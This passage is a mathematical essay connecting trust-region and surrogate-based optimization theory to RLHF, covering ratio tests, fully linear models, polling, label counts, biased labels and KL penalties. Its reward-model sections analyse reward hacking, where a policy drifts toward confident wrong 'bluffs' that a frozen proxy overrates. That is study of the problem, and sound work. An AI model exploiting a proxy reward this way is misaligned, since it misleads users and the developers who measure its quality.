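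A simple correction can make the surrogate match the fine simulation's value and gradient at the current design, provided that the fine simulation supplies gradients. Alexandrov and colleagues describe one that multiplies the coarse simulation by a scaling factor. Suppose the coarse simulation gives a value of 10 and a slope of 2 at the current design, while the fine one gives 12 and 3. The ratio of fine to coarse is 1.2, and its slope is (3 × 10 − 12 × 2)/10² = 0.06. Multiplying the coarse simulation by 1.2 + 0.06*s*, where *s* is the distance moved from the current design, gives a surrogate with value 1.2 × 10 = 12 and slope 0.06 × 10 + 1.2 × 2 = 3 at that design, matching the fine simulation. Away from the current design, the surrogate still uses the physics captured by the coarse simulation.

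### Why the method converges

The proof compares how quickly the surrogate's error and the predicted improvement shrink as steps get shorter. Suppose the curvature of both *f* and *m* is at most *H*. Because the two functions start with the same value and gradient, they can differ by at most *H*Δ² anywhere in the trust region. The predicted improvement shrinks only in proportion to Δ. If the step does at least as well on the surrogate as the best move straight uphill, and Δ is at most ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖/*H*, the predicted improvement is at least ½‖∇*f*(*x*)‖Δ. Dividing the error by the predicted improvement gives

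$$|\rho - 1| \ \le\ \frac{2H\Delta}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

So the ratio approaches 1 as the radius shrinks, unless the gradient is zero. In the worked example, the ratio is 1 − *r*/|*s*|, where *r* is the radius and *s* is the slope. A radius of 4 was acceptable at *x* = 0, where the slope was 6, but not at *x* = 4, where it was −2.

Let τ, between 0 and 1, be the lowest ratio the method accepts. Once the radius falls to (1 − τ)‖∇*f*(*x*)‖/(2*H*), the method must accept the next step, so it cannot reject steps forever. If the gradient's length always stayed above some positive number ε, the radius would stay above a fixed minimum, and every accepted step would improve the true objective by at least some fixed amount. The objective would eventually exceed its upper limit. Therefore, for any positive ε, the gradient's length must fall below ε at some point. A further argument, which requires τ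 to be positive, shows that it eventually stays below ε.

Curtis, Lubberts and Robinson (2018), in *Concise Complexity Analyses for Trust-Region Methods*, use the same reasoning to count rounds. In their version, the radius is a multiple of the gradient's length, and the method shrinks the multiplier after a rejection. The number of rounds in which the gradient is longer than ε is then at most a constant times

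$$\frac{f_{\max} - f(x_0)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where *f*_max is an upper limit on the objective and *x*₀ is the starting design. Asking for a gradient ten times smaller multiplies this worst-case bound by 100.

None of this depends on the particular numbers in Dakota's table. Rieussec and Bastin identify three conditions for a radius rule. The radius must not collapse while the gradients are still large, it must shrink by at least a fixed factor after a poor ratio, and it must not grow by more than a fixed factor after a good one. The first two are enough for convergence when the surrogates' curvature has a fixed limit, and all three give the 1/ε² bound. The five families of rules they checked, which earlier researchers had analysed separately, all meet these conditions. An engineer who leaves a move limit unchanged after a bad prediction violates the second condition.

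### Fully linear models

Many simulations return a value but no gradient, so the engineer cannot check directly that the surrogate's gradient is right. Derivative-free methods replace exact agreement with a limit on error. In the definition that Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019), in *Derivative-Free Optimization Methods*, give in their survey of the field, a surrogate is fully linear on a trust region if, for every step *s* no longer than Δ,

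$$|f(x+s) - m(x+s)| \le \kappa_f\,\Delta^2, \qquad \|\nabla f(x+s) - \nabla m(x+s)\| \le \kappa_g\,\Delta$$

The convergence proofs require the constants κ_f and κ_g to be the same for all designs and radii, so halving the radius divides the permitted error in value by four and the permitted error in gradient by two. The surrogate only has to be about as accurate as the linear approximation that uses the true gradient, and need not be linear itself.

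With *n* design variables, an engineer can build such a surrogate by evaluating the true objective at *n* + 1 points and fitting a linear function through them. For the one-variable objective 6*x* − *x*², a line through the values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 has a slope of 5, while the true slope at 0 is 6. Moving the second point to 0.5 gives a slope of 5.5, halving the error. With more variables, the points must also be spread in different directions. If they all lie nearly on one line, they provide almost no information about how the objective changes perpendicular to that line.

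The error bounds loosen as the number of variables, *n*, grows. When the extra points lie at distance Δ in perpendicular directions, Larson and colleagues' formulas give κ_g = *L*(1 + √*n*/2) and κ_f = *L*(3 + √*n*)/2, where *L* is the greatest rate at which the true gradient changes. For *L* = 1, κ_g is 6 with 100 variables and 51 with 10,000. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (2025) derives a worst-case complexity bound that grows like *n*²/ε² for methods using linear interpolation, so doubling the number of variables quadruples the bound. Engineers often use methods that handle sample points differently from the methods theorists analyse. Chaudhry (2026), in *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees*, narrows this gap by proving bounds for variants close to Powell's own algorithms.

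Without gradients, a low ratio is harder to interpret because the step may have been too long, or the sample points may have been so badly placed that the surrogate gives the wrong direction even for tiny steps. Shrinking the radius fixes only the first problem. A method that always shrank it could stop far from any stationary point just because its surrogate was poor. The algorithm that Gratton and Vicente (2012) use in *A Surrogate Management Framework Using Rigorous Trust-Region Steps* therefore shrinks the region after a low ratio only if it can certify that the surrogate is fully linear there. Otherwise it keeps the radius and evaluates the true objective at more points to improve the surrogate.

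A surrogate's gradient can also be small where the true gradient is not, which would make the method stop too early. When the surrogate's gradient becomes small, Gratton and Vicente's algorithm rebuilds the surrogate on successively smaller regions until the radius Δ is at most a fixed multiple of that gradient's length. The error in the gradient is at most κ_gΔ, so if the true gradient is not zero, the surrogate's gradient will also be nonzero once the region is small enough. This procedure drives the radius to zero as the method converges, whereas with exact gradients the radius can stay well above zero.

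A trust region can be defined by the surrogate's estimated error instead of by distance from the current design. In *A Trust-Region Framework for Optimization Using Hermite Kernel Surrogate Models*, Ullmann, Ehring and colleagues (2025) let the search go anywhere that an upper bound on the surrogate's error is small relative to its predicted value. They also use this bound to avoid expensive simulations, by rejecting proposals that would fail the acceptance test even with the most favourable error the bound allows. The bound depends on a measure of the true objective's complexity, which generally can't be computed. In their experiments, they substitute the same measure of the surrogate, which is never larger than that of the true objective, so the resulting error bound may be too small.

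### One-shot optimization and polling

Booker, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates*, describe what was then standard engineering practice. Engineers evaluated the true objective at a set of designs spread across the available range, fitted a surrogate, optimized it, and ran the expensive simulation once more to check the result. They criticize this one-shot approach for putting too much work into optimization before the search is near a solution. Apart from the final check, it uses every expensive evaluation on designs chosen without regard to where good ones might be. It also provides no next step if the final design is not good enough, which they note is often the case. In the worked example, optimizing the first straight line over the whole range from 0 to 8 gives *x* = 8, where the objective is −16, worse than at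 the start. Training a policy once against a frozen reward model is also a one-shot approach.

Their alternative, the surrogate management framework, restricts designs to the points of a grid, which they call a mesh, and alternates between two steps. In a search step, the engineer uses the surrogate in any way to pick promising grid points and evaluates the true objective there. If one beats the current design, it replaces that design. When searching stops producing improvements, a poll step evaluates the true objective at neighbouring grid points in a fixed set of directions. If a neighbour is better, the method moves there, and if none is, it halves the grid spacing. Each new evaluation also updates the surrogate.

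The convergence theorem for this framework assumes nothing about the surrogate's accuracy. If the true objective is continuously differentiable and each design variable has a lower and an upper limit, the designs come arbitrarily close to a stationary point of the constrained problem, meaning a point from which no small permitted move gives a first-order improvement. A surrogate that is wrong everywhere wastes evaluations but cannot prevent convergence, because the method moves to a new design only after evaluating the true objective there and finding an improvement.

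The guarantee comes from the choice of polling directions. Whichever way is uphill from the current design, at least one of them must point partly that way. With two variables, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, since any uphill direction is within 60 degrees of one of them. With *n* variables, such a set has between *n* + 1 and 2*n* directions. Booker and colleagues use all 2*n*, increasing and decreasing each variable in turn, so that the method can also move along the limits.

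For these 2*n* directions, a short calculation shows what a failed poll reveals. At least one direction has an upward slope of ‖∇*f*‖/√*n* or more. If the gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, a step of length *h* in that direction improves the objective by at least *h*‖∇*f*‖/√*n* − ½*Lh*². Away from the limits, a poll that finds no improvement therefore implies

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}\,L\,h$$

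A grid with any given spacing *h* has finitely many points, so the method eventually runs out of improvements and has to halve *h*. As *h* goes to zero, so does the upper bound on the size of the gradient.

Polling can require many simulations. Booker and colleagues tested the framework on a helicopter rotor blade with 31 design variables, aiming to reduce the vibration that reaches the rotor hub. A complete poll takes up to 62 simulations at about 20 minutes each, or nearly 21 hours if they run one after another. For a policy with a billion adjustable parameters, a complete poll would take more than a billion measurements of true reward. A good surrogate reduces the number of polls by finding improvements in the search step. It can also rank the polling points, so the engineer can try the most promising first and stop at the first success.

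On the rotor blade problem, the framework reached substantially lower objective values than a genetic algorithm or a direct search without surrogates, and it needed far fewer simulations. The comparison slightly overstates the framework's advantage, because its simulation count includes the 59 simulations used to build the first surrogate but not another 97 attempts at that stage that failed to return a value.

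A derivative-free trust-region method found the lowest value of all. It measured distance in the variables' raw units, which differed in size by up to ten orders of magnitude, so its trust region barely let the large-valued variables change. Later analysis showed that these variables had little effect on vibration, so the method had, by luck, confined its search to the variables that mattered. How far a given radius lets each variable change depends on how the engineer measures distance.

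### Combining the two guarantees

Gratton and Vicente replace the poll with a trust-region step. Their method first tries a step from any surrogate or rule of thumb the engineer likes. If that fails, it takes a trust-region step using its own, more carefully controlled surrogate. Without a grid, the search could make endless tiny improvements that never approach a stationary point, so a search step counts as successful only if it improves the true objective by a minimum amount that depends on the trust-region radius Δ, such as a constant times Δ. This is enough to prove that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero. To prove that the gradient converges to zero, they also require that search steps be no longer than a fixed multiple of Δ and that the surrogate be fully linear on the region those steps can reach. These requirements remove much of the freedom that made the search step attractive.

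Li and Kannan's method, described in *Enhancing Model Based Derivative Free Optimization using Direct Search* (2026), switches in the other direction. It starts with trust-region steps and turns to direct search, which compares true objective values without a surrogate, when a step fails even though the sample points are adequate. It returns to trust-region steps after the direct search stops making enough progress. Li and Kannan prove that the method converges to a stationary point for smooth objectives, using fully linear surrogates. Their target problems, such as tuning the settings of machine-learning models, have fewer than 25 variables.

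## Which convergence assumptions a reward model meets

The convergence theorems for trust-region methods apply to RLHF only if the reward model and the labels meet the theorems' assumptions. The following applies to a reward model that developers train once and then freeze.

| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Developers can measure true reward at each trial policy | They can arrange this, at a cost of thousands of labels per test |
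| The surrogate has the right value at the current policy | They can arrange this by adding a constant |
| The surrogate has the right gradient at the current policy | Fails |
| The surrogate becomes more accurate as the radius shrinks | Fails |
| The true objective is smooth | Usually holds |
| Noise is under control | More labels reduce random error but not bias |

### Measuring true reward at a trial policy

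A developer can test a trial policy by asking labelers whether they prefer its responses or the current policy's responses to the same prompts. For a win rate near 50%, a 95% margin of error of 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, and a margin of 1 point takes about 9,600. The 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released would be enough for 27 tests with a 2-point margin. A test with a 2-point margin still misses about half of all real 2-point gains, because a policy with a true win rate of 52% scores below 52% about half the time. Detecting four out of five such gains takes about 4,900 comparisons.

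The ratio test needs more precision because it divides the measured gain by the predicted gain. If the reward model predicts a win rate of 54%, a gain of 4 points, then a margin of error of 2 points on the measured gain becomes 0.5 on the ratio. The developer then can't reliably tell a ratio of 0.25 from one of 0.75. Measuring the ratio to within 0.1 takes about 60,000 comparisons, and halving the predicted gain quadruples that number.

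These figures assume independent labels, but labels from the same person are correlated because they reflect that person's tastes. If each labeler judges 100 pairs and any two labels from the same labeler have a correlation of 0.02, then 2,400 labels provide about as much information as 800 independent ones.

Preferences can be circular, so even if each policy in a series beats its predecessor, the last may lose to the first. Comparing every policy with the same fixed opponent, rather than only with its predecessor, avoids this problem. The true reward of a response is then its probability of beating one of the opponent's responses.

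### Why a frozen reward model has the wrong slope

Let *r*(*y*) be the true reward of a response, *r̂*(*y*) its proxy reward, and λ the tilt strength. For one prompt, the exponential tilt is

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

To see what a slightly stronger tilt does, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to λ. The derivative of ln *Z*(λ) is the policy's average proxy reward, so

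$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\ln \pi_\lambda(y) = \hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[\hat r]$$

A response therefore becomes more probable if its proxy reward is above the current average. Multiplying by π_λ(*y*)*r*(*y*) and adding up over all responses gives the rate at which true reward changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[r\,(\hat r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[\hat r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r, \hat r)$$

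Replacing *r* with *r̂* shows that proxy reward rises at the rate of its own variance. As steps get shorter, the ratio of actual to predicted improvement therefore approaches

$$\rho \ \to\ \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r, \hat r)}{\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(\hat r)}$$

This is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of true reward from proxy reward, among responses from the current policy. When there are many prompts, the developer computes the covariance and variance within each prompt and averages each across prompts, so the arbitrary constant added to each prompt's rewards has no effect.

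The trust-region theorems assume this limit is 1. Even harmless errors can lower it. For example, independent noise with the same variance as the true reward lowers it to 0.5.

Suppose a policy can give plain answers, good answers, or bluffs, which are confident and wrong. The reward model scores plain and good answers correctly but scores bluffs highest.

| | Plain | Good | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
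| Reference probability | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |

As the tilt gets stronger, the averages change as follows.

| Tilt strength | True reward | Proxy reward | Covariance | Variance | Limiting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 1.57 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
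| 2 | 0.47 | 0.95 | −0.14 | 0.37 | −0.38 |

A step from the reference policy to a tilt strength of 1 has a ratio of 0.61, and a step to 0.5 has a ratio of 0.71. As the steps get shorter, the ratio approaches a limit of 0.78. At a tilt strength of 2, every further step lowers true reward, however short.

The convergence proof requires the surrogate's error to shrink faster than the predicted gain as the radius shrinks. A frozen reward model does not meet this condition, because its error in slope stays the same at every radius. Halving the radius therefore halves both the error in value and the predicted gain, leaving their ratio almost unchanged.

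Shrinking the radius can then stall training. Dakota's sample rules halve the radius whenever the ratio is below 0.25, which in the example is the case from a tilt strength of about 1.25 onward. If the next step is 0.1, the remaining steps are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to less than 0.2, so training never reaches the peak at 1.57. The loss of true reward is small here because the curve is nearly flat.

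A developer could correct the slope as Alexandrov and colleagues correct a coarse simulation, by rescaling the surrogate to match measurements at the current point. Multiplying proxy rewards by the measured Cov/Var makes the ratio approach 1 wherever the covariance is positive. But rescaling doesn't change which responses the reward model prefers, so the policy still moves in the same direction. To correct the direction, developers need new information about individual responses, which they can get by retraining the reward model on fresh labels.

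### Where a ratio test stops

Overoptimization begins where the covariance falls to zero. If the developer measures true reward accurately and takes short steps, a ratio test can stop training close to that point, because steps beyond it have negative ratios.

That point need not be stationary for true reward. A small change to a policy multiplies the probability of each response *y* by 1 + ε(*g*(*y*) − E[*g*]), where ε is small and the function *g* describes which responses become more likely. By the same calculation as before, true reward changes at the rate Cov(*r*, *g*). At a stationary point this covariance is zero for every *g* that the policy's parameters can produce, but the ratio test checks only *g* = *r̂*.

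At the peak in the example, the policy gives 30% plain answers, 60% good answers and 10% bluffs. Replacing one percentage point of bluffs with good answers would raise average true reward by 0.02 but lower proxy reward by 0.01, so training on the reward model never makes this change. Training stops with a true reward of 0.50, while a policy that always gave good answers would score 1.

Some such conflict is almost unavoidable. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, when the policy can be any probability distribution over actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

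The first peak may not be the highest either. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the top 10% and the top 0.1% by proxy reward, 1 again for the top 0.001%, and 0 otherwise. Average true reward is then 0.10 for a single draw, 0.91 for best-of-100, 0.10 for best-of-10,000 and almost exactly 1 for best-of-1,000,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-*n* and the exponential tilt if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy reward rises. A developer who stops at the first peak is therefore relying on a local result, like an engineer who uses a trust-region method.

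### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning the share of held-out pairs that it ranks in the same order as the labelers. Covariance can also be written in terms of pairs. If *y* and *y*′ are two independent responses from the current policy, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r, \hat r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[(r(y) - r(y'))\,(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))\big]$$

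Accuracy counts every pair equally, whereas covariance gives more weight to pairs with large differences in reward. Accuracy also depends on which policy produced the pairs. In the example, excluding pairs whose two members are of the same kind, the reward model ranks 95% of pairs correctly under the reference policy. At the peak it still ranks 67% correctly, but the bluffs involve larger differences in reward, so they exactly cancel the benefit of the correct rankings.

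If the reward model ranks every possible pair correctly, no term in the average is negative, so true reward never falls along the tilt. If it ranks any less accurately, true reward can fall. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a lower bound on true reward from a positive correlation between learned and true reward under the reference policy, but that correlation does not by itself rule out a fall either. In the paper's traffic simulation, the trained policy made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

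*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee useful progress. A reward model can rank every response correctly while giving nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The variance of the proxy reward is then close to zero, and so is the gradient that training follows. The paper proves that the time needed to increase expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

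"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" also proves that, for policies with a separate adjustable parameter for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model succeeds by scoring one good response far above everything else. The variance of the reward across responses depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

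Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models, using a stronger reward model as the ground truth. Five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. The sixth ranked responses exactly as the ground truth did, but its scores were closer together.

| Reward model | Accuracy on dataset responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance |
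|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs from the policy | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Half from the policy | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| All from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| Exact ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate model raised ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset responses. These correlations come from only six models, and the perfectly accurate one, whose reward variance was deliberately reduced, contributes to the negative correlation. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain, so accuracy still mattered. With longer training, the imperfect reward models' advantage faded, and ground-truth reward sometimes fell.

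Acceptance tests also need more labels when variance is low, because the predicted gain from a given increase in tilt strength is small. But a developer can estimate the limiting ratio without taking a step, by labeling pairs of responses from the current policy. The developer records the score gap for each pair, as positive if the labeler preferred the higher-scoring response and negative otherwise. When the average of these signed gaps reaches zero, a slightly stronger tilt no longer produces responses that labelers prefer to the current ones.

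If scores for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with those scores, about 1,500 labels are enough to measure the limiting ratio to within 10%. This is fewer than the 60,000 in the earlier example, but the result applies only to short steps. The procedure follows from the algebra and is not an established method for language models.

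A similar problem affects the stopping rule that uses a bound θ on the angle between the true and proxy reward vectors. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements. For a single prompt, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between the two rewards across all possible responses, weighted equally. Almost all of these responses are gibberish that no trained policy would produce, so judgements of a policy's actual responses estimate a different correlation, which changes during training while θ stays fixed.

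### Smoothness

Expected true reward is smooth even if individual judgements are not. A labeler may reverse a verdict because of one word, but the expected reward is an average over responses, and their probabilities change smoothly with the model's parameters. Along the tilt, the covariance itself changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[(r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r])\,(\hat r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[\hat r])^2\big]$$

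If true rewards span a range of width *R* and proxy rewards a range of width *P*, the curvature is at most *RP*²/4 in size. A win rate also meets the theorems' requirement for an upper limit on the objective, because it can't exceed 100%.

Smoothness fails if the deployed system always picks the most probable next word. A tiny change in the parameters can then switch one word and alter the rest of the response, which makes the true reward jump. Larson and colleagues note that a search along the coordinate directions may get stuck at a point where the objective isn't differentiable, even if better points are nearby. For a large network, a limit on curvature may exist but not be useful, because nobody knows its value and the radius it implies may be extremely small.

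### Random noise

Noise disrupts the ordinary ratio test when steps are short. The predicted gain shrinks with the radius but the measurement error does not, so the ratio swings between large positive and negative values. Sun and Nocedal (2022), in *A Trust Region Method for the Optimization of Noisy Functions*, show a case in which these swings shrink the radius so much that progress stops. They assume that errors never exceed ε_f in the objective or ε_g in the gradient, and add a multiple of ε_f to both parts of the ratio. With their typical settings, the multiple is 4:

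$$\rho = \frac{\text{measured gain} + 4\varepsilon_f}{\text{predicted gain} + 4\varepsilon_f}$$

The method then returns again and again to a neighbourhood of the stationary points. For the same settings, every point in this neighbourhood satisfies

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \ \le\ 7\varepsilon_g + 24\sqrt{M\varepsilon_f}$$

Here *M* is the average of the curvature limits for the true objective and the surrogate. After the first visit to the neighbourhood, the objective never falls more than a fixed amount below its lowest value there. The bound is pessimistic, and the gradients in the experiments ended far below it.

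For a frozen reward model, ε_f is the error in measuring true reward and ε_g is the error in the reward model's slope. More labels reduce ε_f but leave ε_g unchanged. In the example with bluffs, the true slope at the reference policy is 0.18 and the proxy's slope is 0.23, so ε_g is at least 0.05. Seven times ε_g is then at least 0.35, which exceeds the true slope. The reference policy is therefore inside the neighbourhood before training begins, and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

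The modified ratio also gives little protection against overoptimization. Suppose the predicted gain is 4 percentage points and ε_f is 2 points. A measured loss of 1 point gives a ratio of (−1 + 8)/(4 + 8) = 0.58, so the method accepts the step and enlarges the trust region. It would accept any measured loss smaller than 6.8 points. Sun and Nocedal designed the change to keep noise from stalling the search, which it does by tolerating some bad steps.

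Other theorems guarantee convergence to a stationary point itself, but they need measurements that become more accurate as the radius shrinks. *Stochastic Optimization Using a Trust-Region Method and Random Models* (Chen, Menickelly and Scheinberg, 2015) requires the surrogate and the measurements to be accurate enough in each round with a fixed, sufficiently high probability, but they may be arbitrarily wrong in the remaining rounds. The guarantee therefore covers occasional failures, such as a bad batch of labels, but not a reward model whose slope is wrong in every round.

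The accuracy requirement determines the number of labels. *Stochastic trust-region and direct-search methods* (Rinaldi, Vicente and Zeffiro, 2022) reviews earlier analyses in which the number of samples per test grows like 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the trust radius, so halving the radius takes 16 times as many samples. For well-behaved noise, such as a normal distribution, the paper reduces this growth to slightly more than 1/Δ², so halving the radius takes about four times as many. The paper's method requires a larger improvement before accepting a short step, since a larger improvement is easier to tell apart from noise, and limits only the error in the difference between the two policies.

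If the measurements can't be made more accurate, a developer can stop optimizing when noise begins to dominate. Augustin and Marzouk (2014) present NOWPAC, a trust-region method for problems with constraints, and calculate how fast errors must shrink near a solution to guarantee convergence. For cases where the user can't control the errors, they add an indicator that detects unreliable evaluations, and they recommend ending the run early.

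### Biased labels

More labels don't remove a bias that labelers share. Suppose a new policy gives longer responses and would win 49% of comparisons under careful judgement, but labelers' preference for length adds 3 points. With 2,400 labels, the measured win rate is about 52%, give or take 2 points. With 240,000 labels, it is still about 52%, but the margin shrinks to 0.2 points, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new policy is better.

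If the same labelers supplied the reward model's training data, the model probably predicts the same gain, so the ratio looks good. Reducing the bias takes a different kind of measurement, such as expert review, more time for each judgement, or comparisons between responses of equal length.

Differences between labelers can also look like progress. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and varied across labelers. If one group judges the first round's policy and another judges the second's, the apparent change in true reward includes the difference in the groups' tastes. Collecting more labels this way does not remove that difference, but having both groups judge both policies does.

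### Polling and searches over a few settings

Polling avoids the slope problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on the surrogate. But for a policy with a billion parameters, one complete poll would take 2 billion tests. At 2,400 comparisons per test, that is 4.8 trillion labels. Even that would be too few, because a small change to one parameter usually alters the win rate by much less than 2 points.

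It is practical to search over a few settings, such as the penalty coefficient, the number of training steps and the relative weight of two reward models. Trying an increase and a decrease in each of these three settings takes six tests, or about 14,400 comparisons, plus the computation for any new training runs. If true reward varies smoothly with the settings, the polling theorem applies however bad the reward models are. But the result is stationary only with respect to those three settings. In the example with bluffs, a search over tilt strength finds the peak at 0.50 but can't find the policy that always gives good answers.

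Some settings suit this approach better than others. Saved checkpoints are a finite list, so the developer can measure each one. Retraining with a new penalty coefficient also changes the random choices made during training, and collecting more labels for one run doesn't remove the resulting variation. If the developer mixes two policies by choosing one at random for each prompt, average reward changes linearly with the mixing probability, so one of the two original policies is always at least as good as the mixture. Averaging the two policies' parameters instead can produce a policy better than either.

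Choosing the best of several noisy measurements repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest measurement will overstate the true win rate by about 1.9 points on average. The developer needs fresh labels to estimate the chosen checkpoint's win rate without this bias.

When there is only one setting to tune, a single batch of true-reward scores can be used to evaluate every value of it. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, reweights responses that have both proxy and true scores to estimate the slope of true reward at each selection strength, then finds the strength at which the slope is zero. They suggest using a language model or a more powerful reward model as the judge where human scores are too expensive, though the judge's scores would also be approximations. Their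 experiments with trained reward models used gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million scores in total.

A batch small enough for people to label can miss the responses that matter. In the example, 2,400 labeled responses from the reference policy would include about 24 bluffs, and the estimated position of the peak would depend heavily on those 24. If the reference policy bluffed once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 2,400 would contain no bluffs 79% of the time, and the estimated curve would then keep rising at every tilt strength.

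## KL penalties as a limit on policy change

Developers usually use a KL penalty to limit optimization against a reward model, and they choose its coefficient β before training. Some choose a KL budget instead. These are two forms of the same optimization problem, and neither involves measuring true reward.

### Penalties and budgets

With a budget *K*, the developer looks for the highest average proxy reward among policies whose divergence from the reference policy is at most *K*. Suppose a policy π* maximizes the penalized objective and its divergence is *K*. Then π* also solves the budget problem, because any policy within the budget that had a higher average proxy reward would also have a higher penalized objective. This argument holds for any set of policies, including the set that a particular neural network can represent.

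The reverse holds for a fully flexible policy. Putting the exponential tilt with strength λ into the formula for KL divergence, and then differentiating, gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\hat r] - \ln Z(\lambda), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(\hat r)$$

The divergence therefore grows with the tilt strength as long as the policy's responses differ in score. Each divergence budget, up to the point where the policy gives only top-scoring responses, corresponds to exactly one tilt strength and so to one β. Proxy reward grows with tilt strength at the rate Var_λ(*r̂*), so it grows with divergence at a rate of 1/λ, or β, per nat. This makes β the Lagrange multiplier of the budget constraint, and a penalized policy is optimal when the marginal gain in proxy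 reward per nat equals β.

In the earlier example with plain answers, good answers and bluffs, the two forms match up as follows.

| Penalty coefficient β | Equivalent budget (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Rescaling the rewards changes the policy under a fixed β but not under a fixed budget. If a new reward model doubles every score, a budget of 0.15 nats still gives the same policy, while a β of 1 now gives the policy in the bottom row. With many prompts, a single β corresponds to a budget for the average divergence, and the policy moves further on prompts where scores vary more.

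Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, has a version that adjusts β during training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) halves β when an update's divergence is less than two-thirds of a target and doubles it when the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. OpenAI's guide *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes this as an approximate way to solve a problem with a KL limit. A developer can apply the same rule to divergence from the reference policy. The rule resembles the radius update in a trust-region method, but it compares the divergence with a target instead of comparing actual with predicted improvement, so the divergence can stay on target while the responses get worse.

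### Three meanings of "trust region"

A KL penalty to a fixed reference policy lacks most of the defining features of a trust region in optimization. Its centre never moves, the developer sets its size by hand or through a KL target, and neither is adjusted using measurements of true reward. It is closer to a move limit, but a move limit normally restarts from each new design, whereas the KL penalty limits the policy's total change from the reference, however many training steps it takes.

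Reinforcement learning researchers also use "trust region" for a limit on each update. Generating responses takes much longer than updating the policy, so algorithms such as PPO often make several updates from one batch. After the first update the batch is stale, because it came from the old policy π_old. The algorithm corrects for this by reweighting the sampled responses:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}\,A(y)\right]$$

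Here the advantage, *A*(*y*), is a response's reward minus the average reward. If the new policy moves far from the old one, a few responses with large weights dominate the estimate. Algorithms that treat each token as a separate action also make another error, because the new policy would reach different partial responses from those in the batch. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the surrogate uses only the old policy's distribution of situations and becomes more accurate as the two policies get closer.

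Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the algorithm that PPO simplifies, starts from a bound on this error. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates it for language models, with *J* for expected reward, measured like *L* from the old policy's average, and *C* for a constant:

$$J(\pi) \ \ge\ L(\pi) - C\,\max_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)$$

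If each update maximizes the right-hand side, *J* never falls. The constant is unknown in practice, so TRPO instead limits the average divergence to a chosen value, as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes. Schulman and colleagues write that no single penalty coefficient works well across problems, or even throughout one training run.

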